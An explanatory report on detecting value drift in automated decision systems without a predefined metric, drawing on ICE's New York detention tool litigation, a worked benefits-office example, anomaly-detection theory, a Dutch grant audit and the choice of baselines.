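# Monitoring automated decisions for value drift without a predefined metric

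## What it means to watch decisions without naming a value

In metric-free monitoring, supervisors watch the whole distribution of an automated system's decisions and raise an alarm when it changes, without saying in advance which changes would be bad. They aim to catch value drift, which is a sudden or gradual change in what the system's decision rule favors or how it weighs competing considerations. The decision rule is the way the system turns the facts of a case into a decision. Most supervision relies instead on named metrics, which are quantities that someone picks in advance because they believe those quantities matter, such as the error rate or the gap between two groups.

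### The detention tool in New York

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests people for civil immigration violations, has used a risk tool since 2013 to advise its officers on whom to detain during deportation cases. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how it works. The tool uses database records and answers from an intake interview to rate a person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high, then turns the two ratings into a recommendation. An ICE officer agrees or disagrees, and a supervisor makes the final decision. At first the tool could recommend release, detention with the option of bond, or detention without bond, or it could refer the case to the supervisor. ICE removed the bond recommendation in February 2015, under President Obama, and the release recommendation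 in June 2017, under President Trump. After that, the tool could only recommend detention without bond or refer the case to a supervisor.

The effect in New York became the subject of a class action, *Velesaca v. Decker*. According to the complaint, in The Intercept's *ACLU Complaint Against ICE for Running Rigged Detainee Release Algorithm* (2020), ICE's New York field office released about 47 percent of the people it rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3 percent between then and September 2019. Some accounts put the second figure at 4 percent. Judge Hellerstein's *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020) reproduces the counts behind these percentages, from an analysis the political scientist David Hausman made for the plaintiffs. Of 874 low-risk cases before June 6, 2017, the office released 348 and set bond in another 61, together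 47 percent. Of 322 later cases, it released 9 and set bond in 3. The 3 percent matches the nine releases alone. Including bond, as the 47 percent does, gives 12 of 322, or just under 4 percent, so 4 percent is the comparable figure.

The 47 percent figure is an average over two periods with different release rates. Koulish and Evans find that the office released between 50 and 70 percent of low-risk people until February 2015, when ICE rewrote the scoring, and only 30 to 40 percent after that.

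The pattern came to light only after the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act. ICE refused, and the NYCLU had to sue to get it, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. Reuters had reported the removal of the release recommendation in 2018, but the people in detention could not see how it had affected decisions overall. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers told The Intercept that each detainee received a basic form stating that ICE had decided to detain them, without the tool's risk rating or its recommendation. The NYCLU already knew what to look for. Its legal director, Christopher Dunn, said in ACLU's *NYCLU Lawsuit* that advocates had "long-suspected" a blanket policy and that the data confirmed it.

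ICE told the court that no such policy existed and that officers considered each case on its facts. Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction on March 31, 2020, concluding that the plaintiffs could probably show that the policy did exist. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, the order barred the office from handling release in any manner "more stringent or more onerous" than before June 6, 2017. Hellerstein thus compared the office with its own past, not with a release rate he thought correct. Deciding whose past should count as normal is a separate problem. His opinion rests partly on a rule of US administrative law that an agency may change its policy but must acknowledge and explain the change. He also cited courts that had inferred an unannounced policy from a run of decisions. In one of those cases, a federal commission had applied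 its schedule of fines more than 300 times and claimed to have departed from it in only 8.

The parties settled in March 2022. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022), ICE agreed to decide every covered case individually and not to refuse release across the board. It did not admit past wrongdoing or guarantee anyone a particular outcome. ICE also agreed to give the plaintiffs' lawyers the officers' worksheets each month and a case-level spreadsheet each quarter. The spreadsheet has 21 fields per person, including both risk scores, the tool's recommendation, whether the officer and the supervisor agreed with it, and the final decision. The settlement did not change which recommendations the tool could make. The tool still could not recommend release, and ICE agreed only to remind its officers in writing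 that they could release someone anyway.

In March 2025 the lawyers returned to court with ICE's own data, which they claimed showed that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 percent, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Hellerstein ruled on August 7 that ICE was in breach. His figures for the whole period since the settlement, reported by Newsday, were release in 0.8 percent of cases and bond in 0.4 percent. He wrote that the office "has not changed its policies or practices in any measurable way." He ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the two groups that brought the case and extended the monitoring by a day for every day of noncompliance, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, a statement from one of the groups, The Bronx Defenders. A lawyer for The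 Bronx Defenders told City Limits that it was not clear what compliance would look like.

A monitor that compared each month from 2022 to 2025 with the month before would have detected almost nothing, because the breach was that the decisions had stayed the same.

### What an audit needs and what a monitor does without

Hellerstein could find a breach in 2025 because the settlement had set a standard to compare the numbers with. Every audit depends on a standard or a stated claim, such as that a tool's errors stay below a certain rate or that officers follow a procedure they have agreed to. Someone first has to decide what to check and what result would count as failure. Otherwise, an auditor can describe the decisions but has no grounds for passing or failing them.

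ICE judged its tool by a named metric, the override rate, which is the share of cases in which supervisors departed from the tool's recommendation. This metric was misleading. Koulish and Evans found that, for people whom the tool rated a low danger to the public, the rate rose from about 15 percent in February 2017 to almost 40 percent in May, as supervisors detained people whom the tool would have released. In June ICE introduced a version that never recommended release, and the override rate quickly fell, so the tool had improved by the agency's own measure. The supervisors had changed their decisions some months before ICE changed the software, which matters for anyone deciding what to monitor.

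A fairness metric might also have missed the change. When an office releases almost nobody, the release rates of any two large groups are both close to zero, and so is the gap between them. An auditor who tracked only the gap between men and women, for example, could have reported progress toward equal treatment. Other metrics would have clearly shown the change, but someone would have had to choose one of them beforehand. Two examples are the release rate among low-risk people and the share of detained people who later win bond from an immigration judge, which the plaintiffs put at about 40 percent.

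Metric-free monitoring needs a record of cases and decisions, a baseline (the set of decisions that counts as normal) and a detector (the statistical procedure that compares new decisions with the baseline). Nobody has to choose an outcome, such as release or bond, to protect in advance.

The bond figures suggest how useful this kind of monitoring might have been in New York. By Koulish and Evans's count, the office offered bond to 21.5 percent of the people it detained in 2013, 14.3 percent in 2014 and 2.3 percent in 2015. In 2016 it offered bond to one person out of 1,525. They write that the public did not know ICE had removed bond from the tool's recommendations. The lawsuit came five years later, and its main comparison includes 2015 and 2016 in the earlier, good period. The office was detaining about 160 people a month in 2015, so a monitor that covered every type of decision would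 probably have raised an alarm within a month or two of the change. The alarm would have alerted ICE's overseers that bond offers had nearly stopped, but they would still have had to find out why and decide whether to object.

### Two reasons why a share can move

Some notation makes it easier to say what has changed when decisions change. Write X for the facts of a case and D for a decision, such as release. P(X) is the share of cases that have the facts X, and taken over all kinds of case it describes the case mix. P(D given X) is the probability that a case with those facts ends in decision D, and this is the decision rule in its exact form. It is a probability because identical facts do not always lead to the same decision, least of all where officers have discretion. The overall share of decision D is then

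P(D) = Σ P(X) × P(D given X),

where the sign Σ means that one adds up the products for every kind of case. Either factor can move the total. The release rate may fall because the rule has become harsher, or because different people are arriving while the rule stays exactly as it was.

Much of the argument in the New York case was about which of the two had happened. William Joyce, a deputy director of the field office, told the court that 2,108 of its 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved a conviction or a pending criminal charge. He also said that more people nationwide were failing to appear at their hearings, and that individual review therefore led to detention for most. The plaintiffs had argued in their complaint that releases should have risen, because people without convictions grew from 13 percent of arrests in 2016 to 36 percent in 2019. Both descriptions can be true, since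 a pending charge is not a conviction. The low-risk figures support the plaintiffs because they compare people with the same rating before and after, although ICE changed how it calculated that rating more than once during the period.

### A benefits office, and the part that chance plays

From here on, this report uses an invented example with rounder numbers. An automated system at a benefits office decides 2,000 claims a month. Half the claimants have steady work records and half have irregular ones. The system approves those with steady records more often.

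| Claimants | Claims a month | P(X) | P(approval given X) | Approvals a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work record | 1,000 | 0.5 | 70% | 700 |
| Irregular work record | 1,000 | 0.5 | 50% | 500 |
| All | 2,000 | 1.0 | 60% | 1,200 |

In an office that handles benefit claims, value drift might mean that a gap between jobs, which used to count as a sign of need, comes to count against the claimant. The office may well have no metric for that. It may track how long claims take and how many decisions are overturned on appeal, but both figures could stay nearly the same when the weight given to a job gap changes.

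Even if nothing changes, the office's approval rate will vary around 60 percent from month to month because the claims differ a little. The standard error is the typical size of this chance fluctuation. For a single month's approval rate it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000), or about 1.10 percentage points. When two months are compared, both rates fluctuate, so the standard error of the difference is larger, at √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000), or about 1.55 points. A drop from 60 to 59 percent is smaller than one standard error, so it isn't evidence of a change. A drop from 60 to 54 percent is almost four standard errors, and chance would be a poor explanation for it.

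The office has to draw a line somewhere between the two. If it raises an alarm whenever the approval rate differs from the previous month's by more than 3.1 points (two standard errors), chance alone will cause a false alarm, one with no real change behind it, about once in 22 months. The power of a test is the probability that it raises the alarm when something really has changed, and it depends on the size of the change. Here, a true fall of 5 points from one month to the next sets off the alarm about nine times in ten, and a true fall of 1 point about one time in eleven. Moving the line further out reduces both false alarms and power. More claims a month would shrink the standard error and make this trade-off less severe.

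The New York change was very large by this measure. The difference between the two low-risk groups was 43 points, and its standard error would have been about 3 points if the rule and the cases had stayed the same. A monitor would not have needed two years of data to detect the change. The office handled about twelve low-risk cases a month after June 2017. If it had still been granting release or bond in 35 percent of them, roughly the 2015 release rate, the chance of it detaining all twelve in a given month would have been less than 1 in 100. Outsiders could not run this check because they did not have the record, and the NYCLU had to go to court for it.

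Most changes will be less obvious than the removal of an option from a menu. Over a year, a system may shift the weight it gives to one fact among dozens while every total stays about the same, and nobody may have thought to protect that fact. Can a monitor flag this kind of value drift when no one has named the value? And do the people who set up the monitor still name a standard when they decide what to record, which past to treat as normal and how large a change to report?

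## Choosing what to record about each decision

Suppose the system at the benefits office swaps its two approval rates, so that it now approves 50 percent of claimants with steady work records and 70 percent of those with irregular ones. The overall rate stays at 60 percent, so a monitor that receives only the decisions won't raise an alarm.

The record is the description of each case and decision that the monitor receives. If the office adds each claimant's work history to the record, the change becomes obvious, because each group's approval rate has moved by 20 points. With 1,000 claims a month in each group, the standard error of the difference between two months is about 2.2 points, so the change is about nine standard errors.

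The record also has to link each decision to its case. If the office charted applicants and decisions separately, neither chart would change after the swap, because the same kinds of people would still apply and the system would still approve the same number of them.

If the office doesn't record work history, it can detect the swap only through another field that correlates with work history. Suppose half the claims come from a northern district, where 60 percent of claimants have steady records, and half from a southern district, where 40 percent do. After the swap, the approval rate falls from 62 to 58 percent in the north and rises from 58 to 62 percent in the south. The 20-point change appears as only a 4-point change in each district, which is less than two standard errors. The office would need about three months of claims both before and after the swap for the difference to reach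 three standard errors. If both districts had the same mix of work histories, the swap would not change either district's approval rate.

How the office categorizes its decisions matters as much as how it describes its cases. In New York, ICE offered bond to people it had detained, then stopped. A record with only two outcomes, detained and released, would not have shown this change, because it would have counted those people as detained both before and after.

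### Fields, embeddings and concepts

The simplest kind of record is a short list of fixed fields, like the 21 columns that ICE agreed to hand over under the New York settlement. Fields are easy to collect, and people can understand an alarm based on them, such as a fall in approvals among people with irregular work records. But someone has to think of each field in advance, and much of what affects a benefits decision may be in a claimant's letter or a caseworker's notes, which don't fit into columns.

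One way to include such text is as an embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or image so that similar inputs get similar numbers. Nobody has to list in advance what might matter in a letter, and an embedding may capture a circumstance that no form has a field for. But the individual numbers have no labeled meaning, so the office can learn from an alarm that the letters or decisions have changed without learning how. The network's training also determines which letters count as similar.

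*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a design for monitoring decisions that language models make, uses both fields and embeddings. It compares how often the model chose each option in a window of 50 decisions with reference frequencies, and separately measures the distance between each new case's embedding and a pool of earlier cases. It computes the embedding only from the case description, so changing the available options doesn't affect it. A change like ICE's removal of the bond recommendation would therefore change the option counts but not the embedding. The swap at the benefits office would change neither, although the design also tracks other signals, such as the model's confidence in each decision.

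A third possibility is to record the answers to yes/no questions written in ordinary words, such as "Does the letter mention a gap between jobs?" Researchers call these "concepts." They are as easy to read as fields and they work on free text, but a person or a language model has to answer every question for every claim. Wrong answers also make shifts look smaller. If the answers are wrong for one claim in ten in each group, a 20-point shift looks like 16 points. Somebody still has to write the questions, unless a language model proposes new ones while the monitor is running.

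*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. A narrow measure quickly detects the change it was built for but may miss others, while a broad measure covers more kinds of change but detects each less well. The paper compares embedding-based and concept-based monitors on three real streams of text and images, one of them from software that drafts clinical notes. The concept-based monitors were fastest when the change affected only a few concepts and was easy to put into words. An office watching for value drift can't know in advance whether the drift will be of that kind.

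### The cost of recording everything

The office cannot avoid this choice by recording everything it can and testing all of it at once. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, explain why with the example of an explorer who ranks the stones in a mine from most to least unusual. One stone is the largest, another is the hardest and a third is the softest. The more attributes the explorer takes into account, the less an extreme value in any one of them affects a stone's rank.

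They prove a version of this for a simplified case. Normal items have d independent attributes that all follow the same bell curve. An anomalous item follows the same pattern except that one attribute is shifted by a fixed amount. The detector flags any item that is improbable enough under the normal pattern, with a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate constant. As d grows, the share of anomalies it catches falls toward the share of normal items it flags by mistake, which is no better than guessing. For large d, the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so four times as many attributes halve it.

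The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that compares one month with another. Suppose the office tracks independent attributes, and one has moved by three standard errors while the others have moved only by chance. A joint chi-square test measures each attribute's change in standard errors and adds up the squares. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold that chance alone would exceed 5 percent of the time. The office could instead test each attribute separately, using a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall false-alarm rate at most 5 percent.

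| Attributes in the record | Chance that the joint test detects the change | Chance that separate tests detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 10 | 49% | 58% |
| 50 | 22% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 15% |

The real change adds 9 to the total on average, however many attributes there are. With one attribute the threshold is 3.8, so an extra 9 is usually enough to cross it. With fifty attributes the threshold is 67.5, and chance alone makes the total vary by about 10 in either direction, more than the real change adds. This chance variation is √(2d), which is where the theorem's square root comes from.

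Separate tests do better in the table because only one attribute changed. If each of the fifty attributes had moved by one standard error, the joint test would detect the change about 98 percent of the time and the separate tests a little over 40 percent. The office would have to guess what kind of change to expect before it could pick the better test.

Reiss and colleagues also found this effect in real data. In one experiment, a detector learned from the medical measurements of healthy patients and then had to pick out patients with diabetes. The researchers added the eight available measurements one at a time, starting with the most relevant. The detector improved until it had four measurements, then got worse with each additional one.

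A more revealing test used embeddings of celebrity photographs, where the anomaly was an unusual style of beard. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a detector that measured how far each photograph was from the normal ones scored about 61 with embeddings from DINO, an image model. A simple classifier trained on labeled examples of the anomaly scored 94 with the same embeddings. The embeddings therefore contained the information about beards, but the detector mostly missed it. An office can't train such a classifier to catch a value drift that hasn't happened yet, because it has no labeled examples of it.

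Embeddings also capture some attributes better than others. On a set of posed portraits, Reiss and colleagues found that detectors with pretrained embeddings scored 98 or more when the anomaly was a person's identity, and 60 or less when it was a facial expression. They attribute the gap to the networks' training, which emphasized object categories. An office that uses an off-the-shelf embedding therefore doesn't choose which attributes its monitoring is most sensitive to, and probably can't list them.

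One of their results supports monitoring without a predefined metric. When they specified the right attribute for a detector to watch in images of cars, it scored 97 at spotting an unusual car model. It scored only 67 when they specified the car's orientation instead, which was lower than any of the four detectors that received no guidance.

The proof covers only the simplified case, and the principle remains a hypothesis for more complicated data. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) nevertheless makes it a rule that a successful detector must use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. Following this rule exactly requires already knowing the anomaly, so Hoshen recommends relying on knowledge of the task. For security cameras, for example, he and a colleague assumed that unusual events would show up in the type of object, its speed or a person's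 posture. He thinks this works in industry, where people know how their equipment fails, but not in scientific discovery, where they don't know what they will find. The benefits office is between the two. It knows from the law which facts ought to matter, but its system may drift toward a fact that the law never mentions.

### The same claims on a different scale

More data would reduce the dilution problem, because smaller standard errors would make a real change easier to detect. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) describes a problem that remains even with unlimited data. The paper examines detectors that flag a case as anomalous when its probability density is low. Density is probability per unit of the scale used in the record, so it depends on the choice of scale.

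Suppose claimants' last monthly wages are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. A tenth of claimants earned less than $100, a tenth earned more than $900, and no wage is more unusual than any other. If the office records the square root of the wage, the scale runs from 0 to about 32. The lowest-paid tenth of claimants are spread over 10 of those units, while the highest-paid tenth are packed into fewer than 2. The density is lowest among the lowest-paid claimants, so the detector flags them. If the office records the square of the wage, the highest-paid claimants are the most spread out and the detector flags them instead. The office can convert each scale into the others without losing information.

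Le Lan and Dinh argue that a sound method should give the same anomalies after any such reversible conversion, and prove that density-based methods do not. For almost any ranking of cases, some reversible conversion makes the densities match that ranking, and it needs to alter only one dimension of the data. When the data have at least two dimensions, a conversion can also swap the densities of an ordinary case and an unusual one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even an analyst who knows the true distribution, and that it has a familiar shape, can't tell from the density alone which cases are odd.

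They illustrate this with an image in which nearly all the pixels are close to black and a few are white. Anyone would pick out the white pixels. But the near-black pixels vary in shade and the white ones hardly do, so both have the same density on the usual color scale, and a perfect density model flags only a certain dark gray.

Their proofs are about continuous quantities such as wages, but they note that categories raise a similar problem. If the office treats "irregular work record" as one category, half its claimants belong to it. If it splits that category into seasonal work, agency work, gaps for illness and so on, each of the new categories may look rare.

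This argument weakens a monitor that flags single decisions as improbable more than one that compares two sets of decisions. At any wage, the density of claims this month divided by the density last month is the same on every scale, because changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh recognize this advantage of ratios, but object that the user then has to supply a second distribution, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. Drift monitoring doesn't require that guess, because the new decisions provide the second distribution. But when data are limited, the office has to estimate the ratio by pooling claims that are close to one another, and which claims are close depends on the scale.

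### The ugly duckling theorem

A theorem that Satosi Watanabe published in 1969 shows that the office cannot define closeness neutrally by counting the properties that two claims share. *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (Blumson, 2022) examines the theorem in detail.

Every possible group of things can be treated as a property that its members share. With three claims, A, B and C, A and B are together in two groups, the one that contains just the two of them and the one that contains all three. The same is true of the other two pairs. In general, any two of n things share 2ⁿ⁻² groups. If similarity is the number of shared properties, all pairs are equally similar. An ugly duckling is then as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, which gives the ugly duckling theorem its name.

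Blumson considers this conclusion absurd and argues that some properties must carry more weight than others. Philosophers who accept this disagree about where the weights come from. Nelson Goodman thought they reflected what people find important, while David Lewis thought some properties were objectively more natural. If Lewis is right, a monitor could in principle use weights that don't depend on anyone's values. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes basing such weights on simplicity, so that properties a shorter computer program can generate count for more. This would sensibly prefer "has an irregular work record" to "has an irregular record and applied on a Tuesday, or has a steady record and applied on another day." But simple properties aren't always the important ones. The first letter of a surname is very simple, while a legal exception for people who care for a disabled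 relative may take a paragraph to state.

The theorem is about how many properties individual things share, and comparing approval rates doesn't require that information. It does not show that all changes in decisions are equal. After the swap, the approval rate fell by 20 points in the steady group and stayed the same in a group drawn equally from both kinds of claimant.

It does apply to detectors that rely on distances between cases, including most that use embeddings. It also affects the choice of groups to compare. Ten yes/no fields produce 1,024 kinds of claim, so the office would receive about two of each kind a month. Those kinds can be combined into more than 10³⁰⁸ groups, and in any month chance alone will have moved the approval rate in a huge number of them, so somebody has to narrow down which groups to compare.

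In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe treats his theorem as related to Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue," which applies to things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. The same puzzle arises in drift monitoring. Suppose the swap took place on June 1, and we call claimants "stirregular" if they had a steady record and applied before June, or had an irregular record and applied later. The system has approved 70 percent of stirregular claimants all along, so in these terms its decision rule never changed. No office would record such a field, because it already has a view about which descriptions of people are natural, and it needs that view before it can say that a rule has stayed the same.

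### Letting software find the groups

Some researchers think that software can do much of this work by searching for groups with unusual outcomes. Algorithm Audit, an organization in The Hague, has built a tool that does this. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on a case where the answer was already known.

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used an algorithm to help decide which students to investigate for wrongly claiming a grant for living away from their parents. It calculated a risk score from the student's type of education, age and distance from the parental home. The algorithm disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background even though its inputs looked neutral, and the disadvantage went unnoticed for more than ten years. In 2024 the government apologized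 and announced €61 million in compensation.

The tool starts with all the students in one group. It finds the group in which a chosen outcome varies most, splits it in two, and repeats this until it reaches a minimum group size. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data to test the differences between the final groups, because a search for differences will always find some by chance. The tool produced three groups from the 2014 data on 214,599 students.

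| Students in the group | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The students in the group with the most high-risk ratings were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The tool had no data on migration background, yet it ranked the groups in the right order. This is the best evidence that a monitor can detect a difference in an unrecorded trait if the recorded fields are closely enough related to it.

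The test was easier than it looks, though, because the tool grouped students by the same three facts that the algorithm used to score them, so the groups were almost bound to differ in risk. Anyone with the scoring rules could have worked out that vocational students living near their parents got high scores. Nobody could have learned the link to migration background from the rules, and the researchers estimated it from separate figures that DUO had requested from the national statistics office. An auditor would probably learn more from this kind of search when a system's rules are hidden or too complicated to read.

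Nobody had to name the disadvantaged group, which helps when a monitor can't record the relevant trait. European privacy law, for instance, restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. But the researchers still had to choose the outcome. They used the share of students rated high risk, because DUO had checked by hand whether the grant was justified for only 3,179 students. OECD's *Unsupervised bias scan tool* describes a version of the tool in which the user also picks the measure in advance, from the false negative rate, the false positive rate and accuracy. This choice can be less restrictive for a drift monitor, because the office could run the search on every type of decision it makes.

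The choice of fields is harder to avoid. The groups in the Dutch case could differ only in education, age and distance. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes another application, to software that detects disinformation, in which the tool grouped social media users by features such as whether their account was verified and how long their posts were. Whoever runs the tool also chooses a clustering method and a minimum group size. Holstege and colleagues considered minimums between 5,000 and 30,000 students and used a statistical index to choose among them. With any of those minimums, a thousand students whom the algorithm treated much worse than everyone else could not have formed their own group.

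They describe the result as a starting point for human experts, who must judge whether a difference is legally discrimination. Their audit compared groups with one another at a single point in time. To find drift, the benefits office would have to choose an earlier period and search for the groups whose approval rates had changed most since then.

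## Choosing the baseline

The benefits office can't look for drift until it decides which decisions to compare the new ones with. Statistical theory doesn't specify this baseline. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of detection methods, counts data as drifting if any two periods have different distributions. Taken literally, this definition means the office could rule out drift only by comparing every period with every other. A working monitor makes only a few of these comparisons, so someone has to choose which ones.

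The baseline could be a fixed period of the system's past or a moving window of its recent past. It could also come from people who do the same work, other offices and their systems, or a written policy.

### The system's own past

The baseline is the period in which the system's decisions are taken as normal. It can be fixed, such as the system's first month in service, or moving, such as the previous month. A moving baseline is convenient because it adjusts to new kinds of claimants and changes in the law. It catches sudden changes but tends to miss slow ones.

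Suppose the approval rate falls by half a percentage point a month, from 60 percent to 54 percent over a year. With 2,000 claims a month, the expected differences, in standard errors, are as follows.

| Month | Approval rate | Fall since the month before | Fall since the starting month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | – | – |
| 3 | 58.5% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 57.0% | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 56.5% | 0.3 | 2.2 |
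| 12 | 54.0% | 0.3 | 3.8 |

Suppose also that the office sets its alarm at 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 points, so that chance alone triggers it in 5 percent of comparisons. If the office compares each month with the one before, the decline raises that rate to only about 6 percent. The office can then expect 0.7 alarms over the year, compared with 0.6 from chance alone, and nearly one in five of them would indicate a rise in approvals. These alarms are unlikely to lead anyone to the decline. If the office instead compares each month with the starting month, the expected difference passes the alarm threshold in month seven.

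A longer moving window is more likely to detect the decline. Once the decline has lasted six months, the expected difference between the current month and the average of the previous six is about 1.5 standard errors, which gives about a 3 in 10 chance of an alarm each month. But a change eventually becomes part of any moving baseline. If approvals dropped from 60 to 54 percent all at once, a month-to-month monitor would have a 97 percent chance of detecting the drop that month. The next month's baseline would be 54 percent, so the drop would not cause another alarm, even if nobody had acted on the first.

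Fixed baselines have a different weakness, because any chance error in the baseline affects every later comparison. If the system's true approval rate is 60 percent but the starting month came out at 62 by chance, about one month in six would cause a false alarm. A full year of 24,000 claims shrinks this error and would move the expected detection of the slow decline from month seven to month five. But a longer period is more likely to mix different decision rules. Koulish and Evans count four versions of ICE's scoring system between 2012 and 2017, so a baseline of everything before June 2017 would combine three of them.

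A one-month baseline also doesn't account for seasonal changes. If more people with irregular work records apply in winter, a July baseline could cause alarms every January. Hinder and colleagues call this seasonal pattern "reoccurring drift." The office could avoid most of these alarms by comparing each month with the same month a year earlier.

They also distinguish incremental drift, in which the distribution itself changes smoothly, from gradual drift, in which decisions come from an old and a new distribution in changing proportions. The slow decline could be either. The system might be getting a little stricter every month, or the office might be moving another twelfth of its claims each month to a new version that approves 54 percent. Both would produce the same monthly rates, so changing the baseline would not help the office tell them apart.

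### Reforms, old injustices and new laws

A baseline taken from the past doesn't show which changes are good. Suppose the office finds that its system has been wrongly rejecting people with gaps between jobs, and correcting the error raises approvals from 60 to 66 percent. That rise is about 3.9 standard errors, while a fall to 54 percent would be about 3.8. The monitor would flag the correction slightly more strongly than the fall because a rate varies less by chance the further it is from 50 percent.

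Monitoring for drift raises no alarm about a system that was unjust from the start and stays that way. If the Dutch student-grant agency had used its algorithm's first year as the baseline, it could have detected a change in the disadvantage to students with a non-European background, but not the disadvantage itself.

The same problem arises when the law changes and the system doesn't. Suppose legislators decide that time spent caring for a relative must count as work. The monitor may well flag an office that updates its system to comply, but it won't flag one that ignores the new law. Even without a new law, people may come to see a rule they accepted twenty years ago as unfair, and a monitor with a past baseline can't detect this.

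### The objection that the past is not neutral

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general form of this criticism in "Lochner's Legacy," a 1987 article about the US Supreme Court. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and for the next three decades it often blocked laws that protected workers. According to *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003), Sunstein argued that the justices' main error was their baseline. They saw market arrangements as natural, although these were created by the common law, the rules judges had developed over centuries. They therefore saw redistributing wealth by law as interference and leaving things alone as neutral.

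In his 1993 book *The Partial Constitution*, Sunstein extended the argument to existing distributions of income, legal entitlements and even preferences, as Bennett explains in a 1994 review, *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*. Sunstein holds that a government needs reasons for leaving things as they are just as much as for changing them.

A monitor whose baseline is the past favors the existing rule, because officials have to explain changing the system but not leaving it alone. Its designer may still call it neutral because it doesn't name a value.

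Among Sunstein's critics, Bernstein disputes the history, arguing that the Court neither considered the common law natural nor set out to preserve the existing distribution of wealth. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) conceded that his article was not a work of legal history, but maintained that the Court did use common-law baselines to question legislation. Their disagreement is about what judges believed a century ago, so it doesn't settle whether a monitor's baseline is neutral.

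Bennett's criticism, which is more relevant here, is that Sunstein never specifies what counts as a good reason and relies on the status quo himself. Sunstein defends private property, for example, because stable holdings let people plan and protect them from the whims of the state. Bennett thinks that if each new measure reopened the whole arrangement, people could never form stable expectations. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, goes further, arguing that a preference for the status quo is sometimes fully rational. On one account he discusses, it is reasonable to favor valuable things that already exist over possible replacements.

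Bennett's point about expectations is a good reason for a benefits office to watch for change. People take jobs and sign leases partly based on how they expect the office to treat them, so an unannounced change can hurt them even if the new rule is no worse than the old one. This reason applies even if the old rule was unjust, whereas the account Nebel discusses requires a judgment about the old rule because it protects only existing things that have value. Sunstein asks for reasons for using a baseline, and both arguments offer reasons for using the past, though neither shows that it is neutral.

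### Other people and other offices

A baseline from outside the system can reveal a fault present from the start. The US Social Security Administration has compared its decision-makers with one another for decades. People whose disability claims it rejects can appeal to administrative law judges, who work for the agency but decide cases independently. A judge's allowance rate is the share of their decisions that go in the claimant's favor.

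In 1980 Congress passed the Bellmon Amendment, which ordered the agency to review these judges' decisions. According to *WC v. Heckler* (1986), Congress was concerned about the accuracy of the decisions, the high number of allowances, and the agency's practice of reviewing only denials. The agency responded by reviewing judges who decided for claimants especially often, a policy that the plaintiffs challenged in *Stieberger v. Heckler* (1985). This use of the peer baseline was one-sided, because it singled out unusually generous judges but not unusually harsh ones. There was some logic to this, since claimants can appeal a denial but have no reason to appeal an award.

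The judges' association also sued. According to LexPlug's *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler Case Brief*, the court concluded in 1984 that reviews focused on allowance rates put pressure on judges. The court thought this violated the spirit of the law guaranteeing their independence, though not any specific provision.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) covers 1,062 judges who each closed more than 200 cases in fiscal year 2023. On average they allowed 57 percent of claims, but individual rates ranged from 6 to 95 percent.

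Chance explains little of this variation. The judges made about 254 decisions each, so if they had all applied the same rule to similar cases, about 95 percent of them would have had allowance rates between 51 and 63 percent. The inspector general reports that most judges had rates between 40 and 70 percent over the previous five years. A monitor that flagged every judge more than two standard errors from the average would therefore flag a large share of them. To find the unusual judges, it would have to compare each one with the actual spread among judges, which means accepting much of their disagreement as normal.

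A peer baseline assumes that the peers decide similar cases. The agency tries to ensure this within each office by assigning cases in rotation, oldest first, but the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Workload Trends* (2012) found exceptions. Cases also differ between offices. Employees told the inspector general that claimants with better access to health care had fuller medical files, which made an allowance more likely, and that heavy industry led to physical injuries that were easier to prove.

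The choice of peers can change who looks unusual. In 2023, a judge in Orland Park, Illinois, allowed 91 percent of claims and a judge in Sacramento allowed 90 percent, which put them 34 and 33 points above the national average. But the Orland Park office averaged 42 percent and the Sacramento office 69 percent, so the judges were 49 and 21 points above their own offices' averages.

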